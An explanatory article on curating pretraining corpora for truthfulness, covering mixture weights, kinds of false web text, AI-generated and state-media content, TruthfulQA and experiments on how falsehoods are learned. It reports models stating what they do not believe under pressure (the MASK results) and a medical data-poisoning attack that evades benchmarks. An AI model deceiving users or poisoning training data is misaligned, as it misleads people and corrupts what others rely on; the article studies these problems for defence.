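# Curating pretraining data for truthfulness: trusted sources, the Pile, and describing how text collections differ

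## Pretraining text, truthfulness and the argument for curation

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and it learns its vocabulary, grammar and most of its facts from text that people have written. Developers gather that text into a very large collection called a corpus, and much of it comes from web pages. Web pages contain errors, superstitions, rumours and deliberate lies as well as accurate material, and a model trained on them can repeat the errors when it answers questions. Curating the data for truthfulness means choosing, filtering, weighting or labelling the corpus so that the model makes fewer false statements. Other methods leave the corpus unchanged and correct the model afterwards, and developers can combine them with curation.

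### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training program takes a passage from the corpus and, at each point in it, has the model assign a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token which did come next gets a higher probability. For a passage of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

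L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a token that it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. The trained model writes an answer by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the text.

Suppose the corpus often contains the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. After the words "if you smash a mirror, you will have", the model lowers its loss by making "seven" likely. The loss does not depend on whether the sentence is true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) write in *Truthful AI* that such training teaches a system to imitate what people would write in a given context. They report that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave the seven-year answer when asked about smashing a mirror.

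Developers measure a corpus in tokens, and the count depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts the text into pieces. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) states that its model was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, and that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers it compares. So two corpora with equal token counts can hold rather different amounts of text.

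A corpus usually combines many sources, such as web crawls, scientific papers, computer code and court decisions. The mixture weight of a source is its share of the training text, counting repeats. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a suite of English-French models, describes a common way to apply these weights, in which a program draws each training sequence from one of the datasets with a probability that the developers fixed beforehand. A source's share of the training text can therefore be far larger or smaller than its share of the collected text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which documents a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, shows the arithmetic for a mixture of about one trillion tokens. One of its sources comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages that most large corpora draw on.

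| Source | Size (GB) | Times read | Effective size (GB) | Mixture weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv papers | 19.5 | 6 | 117 | 2.9% |
| Biodiversity Heritage Library | 35.5 | 0.25 | 8.9 | 0.2% |
| Caselaw Access Project | 77.5 | 1 | 77.5 | 1.9% |
| Openly licensed Common Crawl pages | 58.1 | 6 | 348.6 | 8.7% |

The training run uses the arXiv papers six times but only a quarter of the biodiversity library, so arXiv, the smaller source, gets thirteen times the weight of the library. The developers had trained a separate small model on each source and found that the amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality.

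Web pages dominate the training text unless developers adjust how heavily each source is sampled. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on models for Japanese and English, calculates that sampling its sources in proportion to size would make 97.3% of the training text unfiltered web pages. Its developers tried weights of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in runs of 400 billion tokens each, and chose among the candidate mixtures by scores on Japanese-language tasks. Such weighting is routine, and *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes its effect on performance as substantial and the search for good weights by trial and error as resource-intensive. Developers curating for truthfulness would also adjust the weights, but would choose them to make the model more truthful.

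Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training, the set of later stages, turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented each training stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then midtrained them on 100 billion. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines midtraining as continued training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve targeted skills such as mathematics. A short stage on long documents followed. Post-training then began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The next stage was preference tuning on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and the last was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a reward raises the probability of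 the good ones. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, the stages before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

The example answers are few compared with the pretraining corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for preference tuning. Its experiments follow the Olmo 3 recipe but leave out the reinforcement learning.

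### Truthful, honest and accurate

These words have similar meanings in everyday speech, but their differences matter for curation because a change to the corpus may improve one property and leave another unchanged.

Evans and colleagues define a truthful system as one that states only what is true, whatever it believes, and an honest system as one that states only what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. They call a system undeluded if everything it believes is true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful. In practice, they treat truthfulness as a matter of degree and call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

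Factual accuracy is a property of content. A sentence, a textbook or a belief is accurate if it agrees with the facts, and a corpus is accurate to the extent that its factual claims are. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) apply the term "accuracy" to a model's beliefs, which they take to be the consistent answers it gives when it is not pressured to lie.

In a request for research proposals, Evans imagines a system that believes the Earth is flat and says so. The system is honest but not truthful, because its belief is inaccurate. If it said the Earth was round in order to do well on a science quiz, it would be truthful but not honest. Real models also make statements that differ from their beliefs. Ren and colleagues put 30 models in situations that gave them a reason to answer falsely, then asked them about the same facts in neutral terms. None of the models in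 their main results was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A more accurate corpus might well improve what a model believes without reducing this sort of lying.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test built on popular misconceptions, counts a model as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that answers every question with "no comment" is therefore perfectly truthful, which is why the test scores informativeness separately. The same model would score zero on an ordinary quiz, which counts correct answers. So anyone who claims that a cleaner corpus made a model more truthful has to show that the model did not just begin to say less.

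A detective novel may state that its hero lives at a London address where no such man ever lived. The sentence does not match the facts, but the novelist is not asserting anything about the world, and readers know it. Anthropic draws a similar line in the constitution it has published for its Claude models. The honesty norms there apply to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, such as role-play or a persuasive essay that a user has requested. They also allow Claude to explain what a tarot card means, since the context makes clear that the explanation makes no claim about whether tarot predicts anything. (The constitution uses "truthful" to mean asserting only what one believes, which Evans and colleagues call honesty.) A filter that removed every sentence at odds with the facts would remove most literature. Fiction can still lead a model to give false answers, though. When Lin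 and colleagues questioned GPT-3, it answered that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics. The laws come from Isaac Asimov's stories, and GPT-3 had given a statement that belonged in fiction as the answer to a plain question.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard for AI systems because people can check a statement against the world, while it is unclear what a language model believes or whether "belief" is the right word. They also worry that a rule requiring honesty alone would favour systems that come to believe convenient falsehoods. Their standard requires a system only to avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that current AI systems could have recognised as such. Evans adds that a system that repeats an expert consensus might still count as truthful if the consensus later proves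 wrong. This makes the standard usable for someone choosing texts, who can only draw on the best sources available.

### Three proposals for the training data

*Truthful AI* treats changing the corpus as one of several ways to make a model more truthful. A well-chosen prompt, the text placed before the question, can already help, and so can fine-tuning on a small dataset that rewards true answers. Evans and colleagues expected larger models to gain a better implicit grasp of evidence, argument and proof, and in what they call a rosy scenario, these cheap methods would be enough to draw it out. They describe changing the corpus as more substantive and more costly, and would probably combine it with the cheaper methods. They made three proposals.

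1. **Create and filter text for accuracy.** Developers would write new texts and filter existing ones so that the dataset becomes more accurate and also explains more. This might mean giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions among scientists, and less to unreliable material. Evans and colleagues point here to the Pile, an open corpus assembled from 22 sources.
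2. **Add annotations of truthfulness.** The false text stays in the corpus with a label attached. The labels could come out of an existing product, as when social media users flag false posts, or annotators could write them for the purpose.
3. **Add grounding information.** Maps, pictures, sensor readings and database entries would accompany the text, so that the training data also contains something that bears on whether a statement is true.

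The proposals affect prediction in different ways. Filtering and weighting change how often false continuations appear in the training data. Annotation changes the context in which they appear. If a label regularly precedes or follows false passages, the model can learn to associate the two, and a developer can later ask for the kind of text that doesn't carry the label. Grounding gives the model evidence to predict from, so a description of a coastline can depend on the map beside it as well as on what writers tend to say about coastlines.

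Even a perfectly accurate corpus would leave one source of false answers. People write "I don't know" when they don't know something, but Evans and colleagues note that a model's knowledge has different gaps from theirs. Imitating people is therefore a poor way for a model to learn when to admit ignorance. In his request for proposals, Evans lists other unknowns about special datasets: how their benefits change as models and datasets grow, whether those benefits hold up on unfamiliar kinds of input, and whether the aim of imitating text eventually conflicts with truthfulness.

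*Truthful AI* also forecast in 2021 that AI systems will ultimately generate most of the text on the web, which may make it difficult to filter for factual accuracy. The same difficulty would affect retrieval, a related method in which a model looks up facts in a trusted source when it answers. Retrieval shifts much of the work to building trustworthy sources.

### The argument in five premises

The case for curating a corpus for truthfulness rests on a chain of claims:

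1. Web text contains many falsehoods.
2. A model trained to predict those falsehoods repeats them.
3. Falsehoods can be found at the scale of a corpus.
4. Changing the corpus makes the model's answers more truthful, at an acceptable cost.
5. The gain survives post-training.

Evans and colleagues argue for premises 1 and 2 together. Human writing contains many untruths, and models get better at reproducing human writing as they grow, so growth alone should not solve the problem. They call this argument speculative. Premise 1 also needs a careful definition of what counts as an untruth, since novels and tarot manuals would inflate a simple count of sentences that don't match the facts.

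Premise 3 is about feasibility. If a token averages three quarters of an English word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 30,000 years to read Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens. Software therefore has to do nearly all of the finding, either by judging claims or by using a sign that is easier to check, such as where a text came from.

The cost in premise 4 includes both computing and lost information. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing for their 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million, and a clean test of a curated corpus requires training a second model on the uncurated text for comparison. Small models make the test cheaper, but the result may not carry over to large ones. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* explains that, for data quality in general, a smaller amount of good data may serve a model better than a larger amount of poor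 data, but removing the poor data reduces the amount of distinct information in training. For example, an unreliable website may be the only place where some true fact is written down.

Premise 5 requires that a model pretrained on a curated corpus still give more truthful answers than one pretrained on an uncurated corpus after both go through the same post-training. Post-training could remove this difference by correcting the uncurated model so well that curation adds nothing. It could also remove it by teaching both models new falsehoods. Evans and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to do this wherever the people or signals that supply the reward don't reliably penalise untruths, for instance when the reward is a click on a headline.

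## False and harmful text on the web

The case for curation starts from the claim that web text contains many falsehoods. Individual falsehoods are easy to find, but their share of web text is uncertain. Researchers have measured how much web text is machine-written and how much comes from state media, but it is harder to measure how much is false.

### How pages enter a corpus

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages. It starts from a list of addresses, fetches those pages and adds any new links it finds to the list. It can't fetch the whole web, so its operators often favour sites that many other sites link to. PageRank, the best-known score of this kind, rates a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. A hoax can score well on such a measure even if many of the links to it come from people mocking it.

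Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, counted an average of 2.74 billion page captures in each Common Crawl snapshot since 2019. A typical snapshot took about 13 days, or about 2,400 pages a second. The crawler checks whether it is allowed to fetch a page and whether the download worked, but nothing in the process compares statements on the page with other sources.

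Access rules also affect what the crawler collects. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in the methodology of *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, that pages behind a paywall or login are probably underrepresented. Publishers can also ask crawlers not to collect their pages. State media, by contrast, usually publish a great deal and let people read it for free.

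Developers then filter the crawled pages. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, audited an early example, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which comes from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its filters removed lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that a language detector did not confidently class as English, and pages with any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The full set of filters cut 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion, but none of these filters checked whether the text was true. The 25 largest sites in the cleaned corpus included reputable sources such as Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and several open-access science publishers, but Dodge and colleagues did not measure how much of the corpus was true.

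### Kinds of false text

Some false statements are honest errors, as when a travel blogger names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Software makes errors too. The largest site in C4 was Google's patent search, which translates foreign patents into English by machine. Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require another language, though some may have had human translations. Banerjee and Rubungo (2022), in *Dissecting LLMs*, quote the English version of a Chinese patent, in which its other purposes "also can become cheer and bright". Many older patents also went through character recognition, which misreads some words when it turns a scanned page into text.

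Other false statements were true when they were written. A page from 2005 that counts nine planets was correct until astronomers reclassified Pluto the following year. Dodge and colleagues looked up when the Internet Archive had first recorded a million of C4's web addresses. They estimated that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and that a smaller number were 10 to 20 years old. The archive sometimes records a page months after it appears, so some pages were older than estimated. Unless the text includes its date, a model has no indication that the statement is outdated.

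Many more people repeat a popular myth, such as the belief that people use only ten per cent of their brains, than repeat a blogger's mistake. Developers routinely delete duplicate pages, but this leaves pages that tell the same myth in different words. Accurate pages also contain the myth, since a writer usually has to state it to correct it.

Satire depends on readers recognising it. *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper, once reported that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. Visitors to its website can tell this is a joke from the newspaper's name at the top of the page. But researchers often prepare web text with programs such as Trafilatura, which keeps the main text and removes menus, headers and footers, and may remove the newspaper's name with them. Fiction can lose its title page in the same way.

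Commercial spam is written to sell something or attract clicks, and its authors profit whether or not it is true. For example, a page might claim that a fuel additive will halve a car's petrol consumption. Health misinformation overlaps with spam when the author has a remedy to sell, but sincere believers also spread it. Many people with nothing to gain repeat the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which large studies have refuted.

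Organised propaganda comes from governments or political groups. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet secret service, spread a story that the United States had created the AIDS virus as a weapon. Propagandists also mislead by making true statements and leaving out inconvenient facts, so checking each sentence may find little wrong with their articles.

Machine-written pages can contain any of these falsehoods and new ones. For example, a language model that writes a travel guide may invent a museum. The Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet* reports that Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, worries that such errors will enter shared records like Wikipedia and that machine-written text will end up back in training data.

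### False text and harmful text

Text counts as harmful here if someone is likely to get hurt because people read it or act on it. Some harmful text is accurate, and plenty of false text does no damage.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| True | Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level | Correct instructions for making a nerve agent |
| False | A horoscope that promises everyone born in May a lucky Tuesday | A page that recommends drinking bleach to cure malaria |

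Developers curating for truthfulness want to remove false text, while those curating for safety want to remove harmful text. Some text, such as a claim that bleach cures disease, is both. But a perfectly accurate corpus could still teach a model to make a nerve agent, and a corpus free of dangerous text could be full of astrology. Whether text is harmful also depends on circumstances, since a horoscope becomes harmful when someone consults it instead of a doctor.

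Developers often filter their corpora for toxicity, meaning insults, hatred and obscenity. These filters miss politely worded falsehoods, such as a calm article claiming that a vaccine causes autism, and they can remove accurate pages, such as one about sexual health. C4, for example, excluded any page containing a word from its list of banned words, which removed about 30 million pages and 42 billion tokens. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, health, law or politics. The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English.

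A classifier that scores whole passages should handle the sexual health page better than a word list. But it learns from people's ratings of how offensive a passage is, and those ratings depend little on whether the passage is true.

### How much text machines have written

Recent measurements of machine-written text range from a tenth to a third of pages, depending largely on which pages the researchers count. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, drew monthly samples of newly published websites from the Internet Archive. Visokay and colleagues and Bestvater and colleagues sampled Common Crawl, which also holds old pages. All three teams counted AI-edited text as well as AI-written text.

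| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published, by mid-2025 | 35% |

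The two figures of 35% agree fairly well, although only 10% to 15% of the pages that Bestvater and colleagues sampled carried a publication date, and those pages may not be typical. The estimates of 10% and 33% for English pages are harder to reconcile, because both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, an open model from the company Pangram.

Much of the gap comes from how the teams treated the detector's mistakes. Suppose a share p of pages contains AI text. The detector flags a share s of those pages, and it wrongly flags a share e of the human-written ones. The total share it flags is then

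f = p·s + (1 − p)·e

so that p = (f − e) / (s − e). Bestvater and colleagues reported f. Visokay and colleagues estimated p, using a more elaborate model that lets the error rates vary with language, length and type of site, and they added a second detector for English pages. They treated flags on pages captured before 2022 as false alarms, which gave them e. Benchmark texts of known origin gave them s. On English pages their settings produced false alarms 4.5% of the time, against about 1% for Bestvater and colleagues, who had evidently set a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold also misses more AI text.

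If both English figures described the same pages, the formula would imply that Bestvater and colleagues missed about seven in ten pages with AI text, which may be too many for the threshold alone to explain. The samples also differ, because Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with less than 500 characters of main text. Their estimate is better founded because they corrected it, but the correction assumes that the detectors perform about as well on web pages as on benchmarks.

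The studies agree about where AI text is common. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages but on about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. It was more than twice as common on the sites with the fewest links from other sites (27.5%) as on those with the most (11.6%). They estimate that the overall share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

These figures don't measure how often the text is wrong. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether more AI text goes with more false statements. They had a language model extract up to five checkable claims from each website, and 50 people searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, or having conflicting or insufficient evidence. Across 33 months, the share of refuted claims did not rise with the share of AI text (correlation −0.19, not statistically significant), although three quarters of the Americans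 they surveyed believed that it did.

The test was weak. It covered roughly 250 websites, about eight a month, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. With so few, chance variation could easily hide a real trend. The method also skipped vague or unverifiable claims, which may be common in machine-written pages.

### State media and propaganda

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched for state media in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open pretraining corpora built from Common Crawl. They matched the outlets in a public database of state and public media to web addresses, then extracted every page from those addresses, which yielded 118 million articles.

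In the English corpus, state media supplied 0.36% of pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Outlets under government editorial control accounted for 39% of those state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share rose mainly because independent public broadcasters almost vanished, falling from about 22 pages in every 10,000 in the corpus to little more than one. Controlled outlets rose only from about 14 pages in every 10,000 to about 18. Li and colleagues attribute the change since 2024 to publishers who opted out of crawling, a process that can remove reliable sources from a corpus without any developer deciding to drop them.

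State media make up a larger share of pages in languages with little text online. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2. Government-controlled outlets produce 58.5% of those, or roughly one in ten of all Uyghur pages. In Belarusian, pages from government-controlled outlets are about one in twenty. Russian and Chinese have far more state media pages in total, but they also have so much other text that these pages make up only 1.0% and 0.2%, respectively.

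Li and colleagues counted outlets, and controlled outlets also publish routine material such as football results and weather forecasts. Some of their labels are also debatable. They class Al Jazeera as controlled, and because they apply the 2025 labels to every year, they class the American broadcaster Voice of America as controlled throughout. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%.

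The Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian news in many languages, has received more attention than most state media because of fears that it targets chatbots. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four chat assistants with web search on 100 claims, each phrased six ways. Twenty of the claims concerned the war in Ukraine and came from Russian disinformation campaigns. On that topic, the assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. Low-credibility sites made up 4.6% of GPT-4o's rated sources on the war and 1.5% of Perplexity's.

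These results concern retrieval, so a citation shows only that the page was available on the day of the question. The underlying model may never have trained on that page, and the assistant may have cited it to reject its claim. Vykopal and colleagues also chose claims that Russian campaigns had spread, so a search was bound to find some of the pages that spread them.

Researchers can show that a model trained on a page only by finding the page in the model's training corpus. Li and colleagues could do that because FineWeb is open, but most leading developers do not publish their training data. Finding the page does not prove that it changed the model's answers, since the model may have learned the same claim elsewhere or not learned it at all. Proving that requires an experiment. Li and colleagues cite one by Waight and colleagues (2026), in which further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated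 media made models' answers more favourable to the Chinese government. In their own experiment, which concerned retrieval, Li and colleagues gave models articles from one country's state media along with questions about territorial disputes, and the answers shifted towards that country's claims.

The distinction matters for curation because removing the Pravda network from a corpus would not stop an assistant from finding it through a search.

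### Why the share of false statements is unknown

Nobody appears to have published a sound estimate of the share of false statements in a pretraining corpus. A random sample would be enough, so the size of the corpus is not the main obstacle. If 5% of claims were false, checking about 1,800 independent claims would estimate that share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. A real study would need more, because claims from the same page tend to be right or wrong together. It would still be feasible, since the checkers in the study by Dolezal and colleagues took 41 minutes on average to check claims from five articles.

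Any measure of how much web text is false depends on which statements count as factual claims. A page may contain a hundred statements, including opinions, predictions, jokes and sales talk. Researchers also have to set fiction aside and decide whether a myth the writer later corrects counts as an assertion. Dolezal and colleagues left this selection to a language model, and a different model or instruction would have produced a different set of claims.

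Many claims are hard to check. For example, nobody outside a small firm may know whether it opened in 1987. If a tenth of the claims lack enough evidence to judge, the true error rate could be anywhere in a range ten percentage points wide, which is too wide to be useful if the rate is about 5%. Checkers also have to choose whether to judge a claim by the facts when it was written or by the facts today.

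Each corpus would need its own estimate of how much false and harmful text it contains, because filtering and mixture weights make its proportion differ from the web's. C4, for example, kept about a ninth of the tokens it started from.

The overall share of false text may also be the wrong measure for predicting how a model will answer a particular question. A corpus could be 99% accurate and still contain more pages that repeat the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains than pages that correct it.

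## How false text in training becomes false answers

The second premise in the case for curation is that a model trained to predict falsehoods repeats them. Models also give false answers for other reasons, and they often answer correctly even when their training text contains plenty of nonsense on the subject.

### Imitative falsehoods

When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 to multiply 1241 by 123, it answered 14812 instead of 152,643. Its training data contained many multiplications, but it had not learned from them how to do new ones. It is unlikely to have copied the wrong figure from a web page. When they asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 answered that it can help, a popular piece of medical folklore. They call the coughing answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely under the distribution of the model's training text.

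A larger model usually reaches a lower loss, so it should multiply more reliably but also repeat the folklore more often. Lin and colleagues use the term "inverse scaling" for cases where larger models do worse. Deleting false pages from the corpus might fix the error about coughing, but it wouldn't improve the multiplication.

### What TruthfulQA measured

Lin and colleagues wrote TruthfulQA's 817 questions to provoke imitative falsehoods. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Of the several model families they tested in 2021, the best result came from the largest GPT-3 model, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who could search the internet. The gap was wider when answers also had to be informative, with 21% for GPT-3 and 87% for the person.

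The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, trained on the Pile, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Some of this decline may only reflect the small models' vaguer answers. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. But Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, which scores the probability a model gives to the true answers on a list, so vague answers can't raise the score. On this version, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was still 12% less truthful than a small one, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

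The low scores may also reflect how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more without testing them. This procedure favors questions that GPT-3 gets wrong for any reason, which could include odd phrasing as well as popular myths, so it partly explains GPT-3's own low score.

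Lin and colleagues checked this in several ways. GPT-Neo/J wasn't used to select the questions, yet its larger models also did worse. The researchers changed one to three words in questions to turn them into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these in every family. Rewording the original questions hardly changed the scores. Odd phrasing therefore can't explain most of the failures, though Lin and colleagues concede that some weakness in how the models handle meaning is harder to rule out. None of these checks involved searching the training text for the false answers, so the link to the corpus remained an inference.

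Inverse scaling also turned out to be less general than it looked. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, cite a follow-up by Wei and colleagues (2022), who found that truthfulness fell with size at first but rose again in still larger models. They also note that a model can gain points on the test by learning to deny things, because many of the questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite several studies in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The 2021 scores are therefore a poor guide to how current assistants answer, since they come from models that had mostly just learned to imitate text.

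### When the corpus contradicts itself

A corpus that contains a myth usually contains corrections of it too. Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that a model infers a truthful or untruthful persona from the context and answers accordingly, rather than giving each answer as often as it appears in the training text. A persona is their term for the character shared by a group of writers. No writer is right about everything, but writers who are reliable on one subject may resemble those who are reliable on another, for instance in using a formal style. A model can therefore predict a passage better if it infers which group the writer belongs to.

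They tested this first on Alpaca, a model already trained to follow instructions. They recorded Alpaca's internal activations as it processed TruthfulQA questions, then trained a simple linear classifier to predict from those activations whether the coming answer would be truthful. The classifier reached an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, of about 65%. This was better than guessing, so the activations contained some information about truthfulness before Alpaca began to answer. But the classifier was far from perfect, and it may have been detecting the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

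They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The questions share no facts, so learning that blood type does not affect personality should not help with a question about the weather. Even so, truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced the automatic score to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. Training on 20% of the questions worked about as well as training on 80%, which suggests that Alpaca was learning which of its existing answers to give.

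The gain was much less certain on a separate set of 83 misconceptions, where truthful answers rose from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Some of the improvement on TruthfulQA may therefore come from habits that suit that test, such as answering "no".

Alpaca's training text was too large and varied to trace where a persona might come from, so Joshi and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset in which named agents wrote equations using operators with a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, but some agents used it for subtraction. In one version, some agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the others at most 20%. In the other version, each agent was truthful about some operators and not others, with little overlap between agents.

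Joshi and colleagues trained small models on these equations and then introduced an operator that some agents had never used. When the data included a group of consistently truthful agents, the model used the operator's true meaning to continue an equation by a truthful agent that had never used it. Without such a group, the model used the false meaning even for the most truthful of these agents, because the agent most similar to it had been wrong about that operator. Both datasets contained true equations for every operator, but only the first let the model distinguish truthful agents from the others.

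If real models work like this, where a true statement appears matters as well as how often it appears. A corpus in which reliable writers are easy to recognise would help a model more than one in which the same true statements are scattered among unreliable writers. Joshi and colleagues suggest that notes from fact-checking sites could signal which text is reliable, which is the idea behind labelling false text instead of deleting it. However, their artificial world makes the task easier than it is on the web, because each equation begins with the name of its agent and truthful agents agree about nearly everything. A web page may give no clue to who wrote it, and real experts often disagree. A model might also identify truthful personas by superficial features such as formal style, and it would then treat a well-written hoax as true.

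Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied what happens when there are no authors to tell apart. He trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one in the same format. The experiment draws on data compression, where a program can use a model's predictions to compress text, and better predictions give a smaller file. Correct solutions all follow from the same few rules, but a model would have to memorise each random error separately. Training might then favour the truth because it takes up less of the model's capacity. A false rule applied consistently would take up just as little, so training would not favour the truth over it.

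The usual way to test such a preference is to take a correct answer and one incorrect answer and see which the model considers more likely. Krestnikov shows that this comparison is misleading when an error can take several forms. Suppose half the solutions in the corpus are correct and the other half are spread evenly over ten different wrong answers. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. The correct answer wins every comparison, although the model gives false answers half the time. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with all the possible wrong ones together:

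share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all wrong answers)

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the error takes.

The effect appeared much smaller under the new measure. In a model with 86 million parameters trained on random errors, the correct answer won 87.4% of the pairwise comparisons but received only 59.0% of the probability. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer on the main corpus, although the pairwise test had suggested a strong one. The new measure tends to underrate small models because they assign some probability to answers that never appeared in training, so it could have missed a weak preference.

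Krestnikov repeated the test with larger models and varied how predictable the false answers were. In one condition, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which error the corpus contained, so a model could learn to predict the error.

| False answers in the corpus | Correct share, 474 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 99.0% |
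| Random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From one consistent false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Predictable from one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |

The models modestly preferred the truth to random errors, but did not prefer it to a consistent false rule. Predictable errors pushed the correct share below 50%, but the models had not necessarily learned those errors. The correct answer was still more likely than the particular false answer in the corpus, so the models may just have become less confident in it. With a consistent false rule, frequency determined which answer the models preferred. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%.

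These results do not establish that compression is the cause. In an earlier version, Krestnikov claimed that models filter a false system more strongly when it takes more information to describe. He withdrew the claim after the new measure showed no such trend, and now treats compression only as the motivation for the experiments. One consistent false rule also broke the pattern. It altered only the first multiplication in a solution, and the correct answer kept 55.6% of the probability. He could not explain why. The models are small and most of the evidence comes from formal mathematics, although they also failed to filter a consistent substitution in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as Japan for France throughout.

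With those limits, the findings suggest that curators should pay more attention to falsehoods that many people repeat than to scattered errors. Honest errors tend to differ. For example, one blogger names Sydney as the capital of Australia and another names Melbourne. Training may partly filter out such mistakes. People who repeat a myth or a piece of propaganda all make the same false statement, so the number of pages that repeat it and the number that contradict it are likely to matter more.

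### How little false text is enough

A small amount of false text can do harm even in a very large corpus. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in the Pile, or one in every 100,000, with medical misinformation. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each passage found harmful medical errors more often in passages from the models trained on the altered text. These models did as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on the original text, so those tests would not have revealed the damage.

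In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or about ten novels, and a corpus may not contain vastly more than that about one narrow medical question. The misinformation could therefore be a tiny share of the corpus but a large share of its text on that question. The experiment also simulated a deliberate attack, so its result does not directly apply to the scattered errors that a corpus contains by accident.

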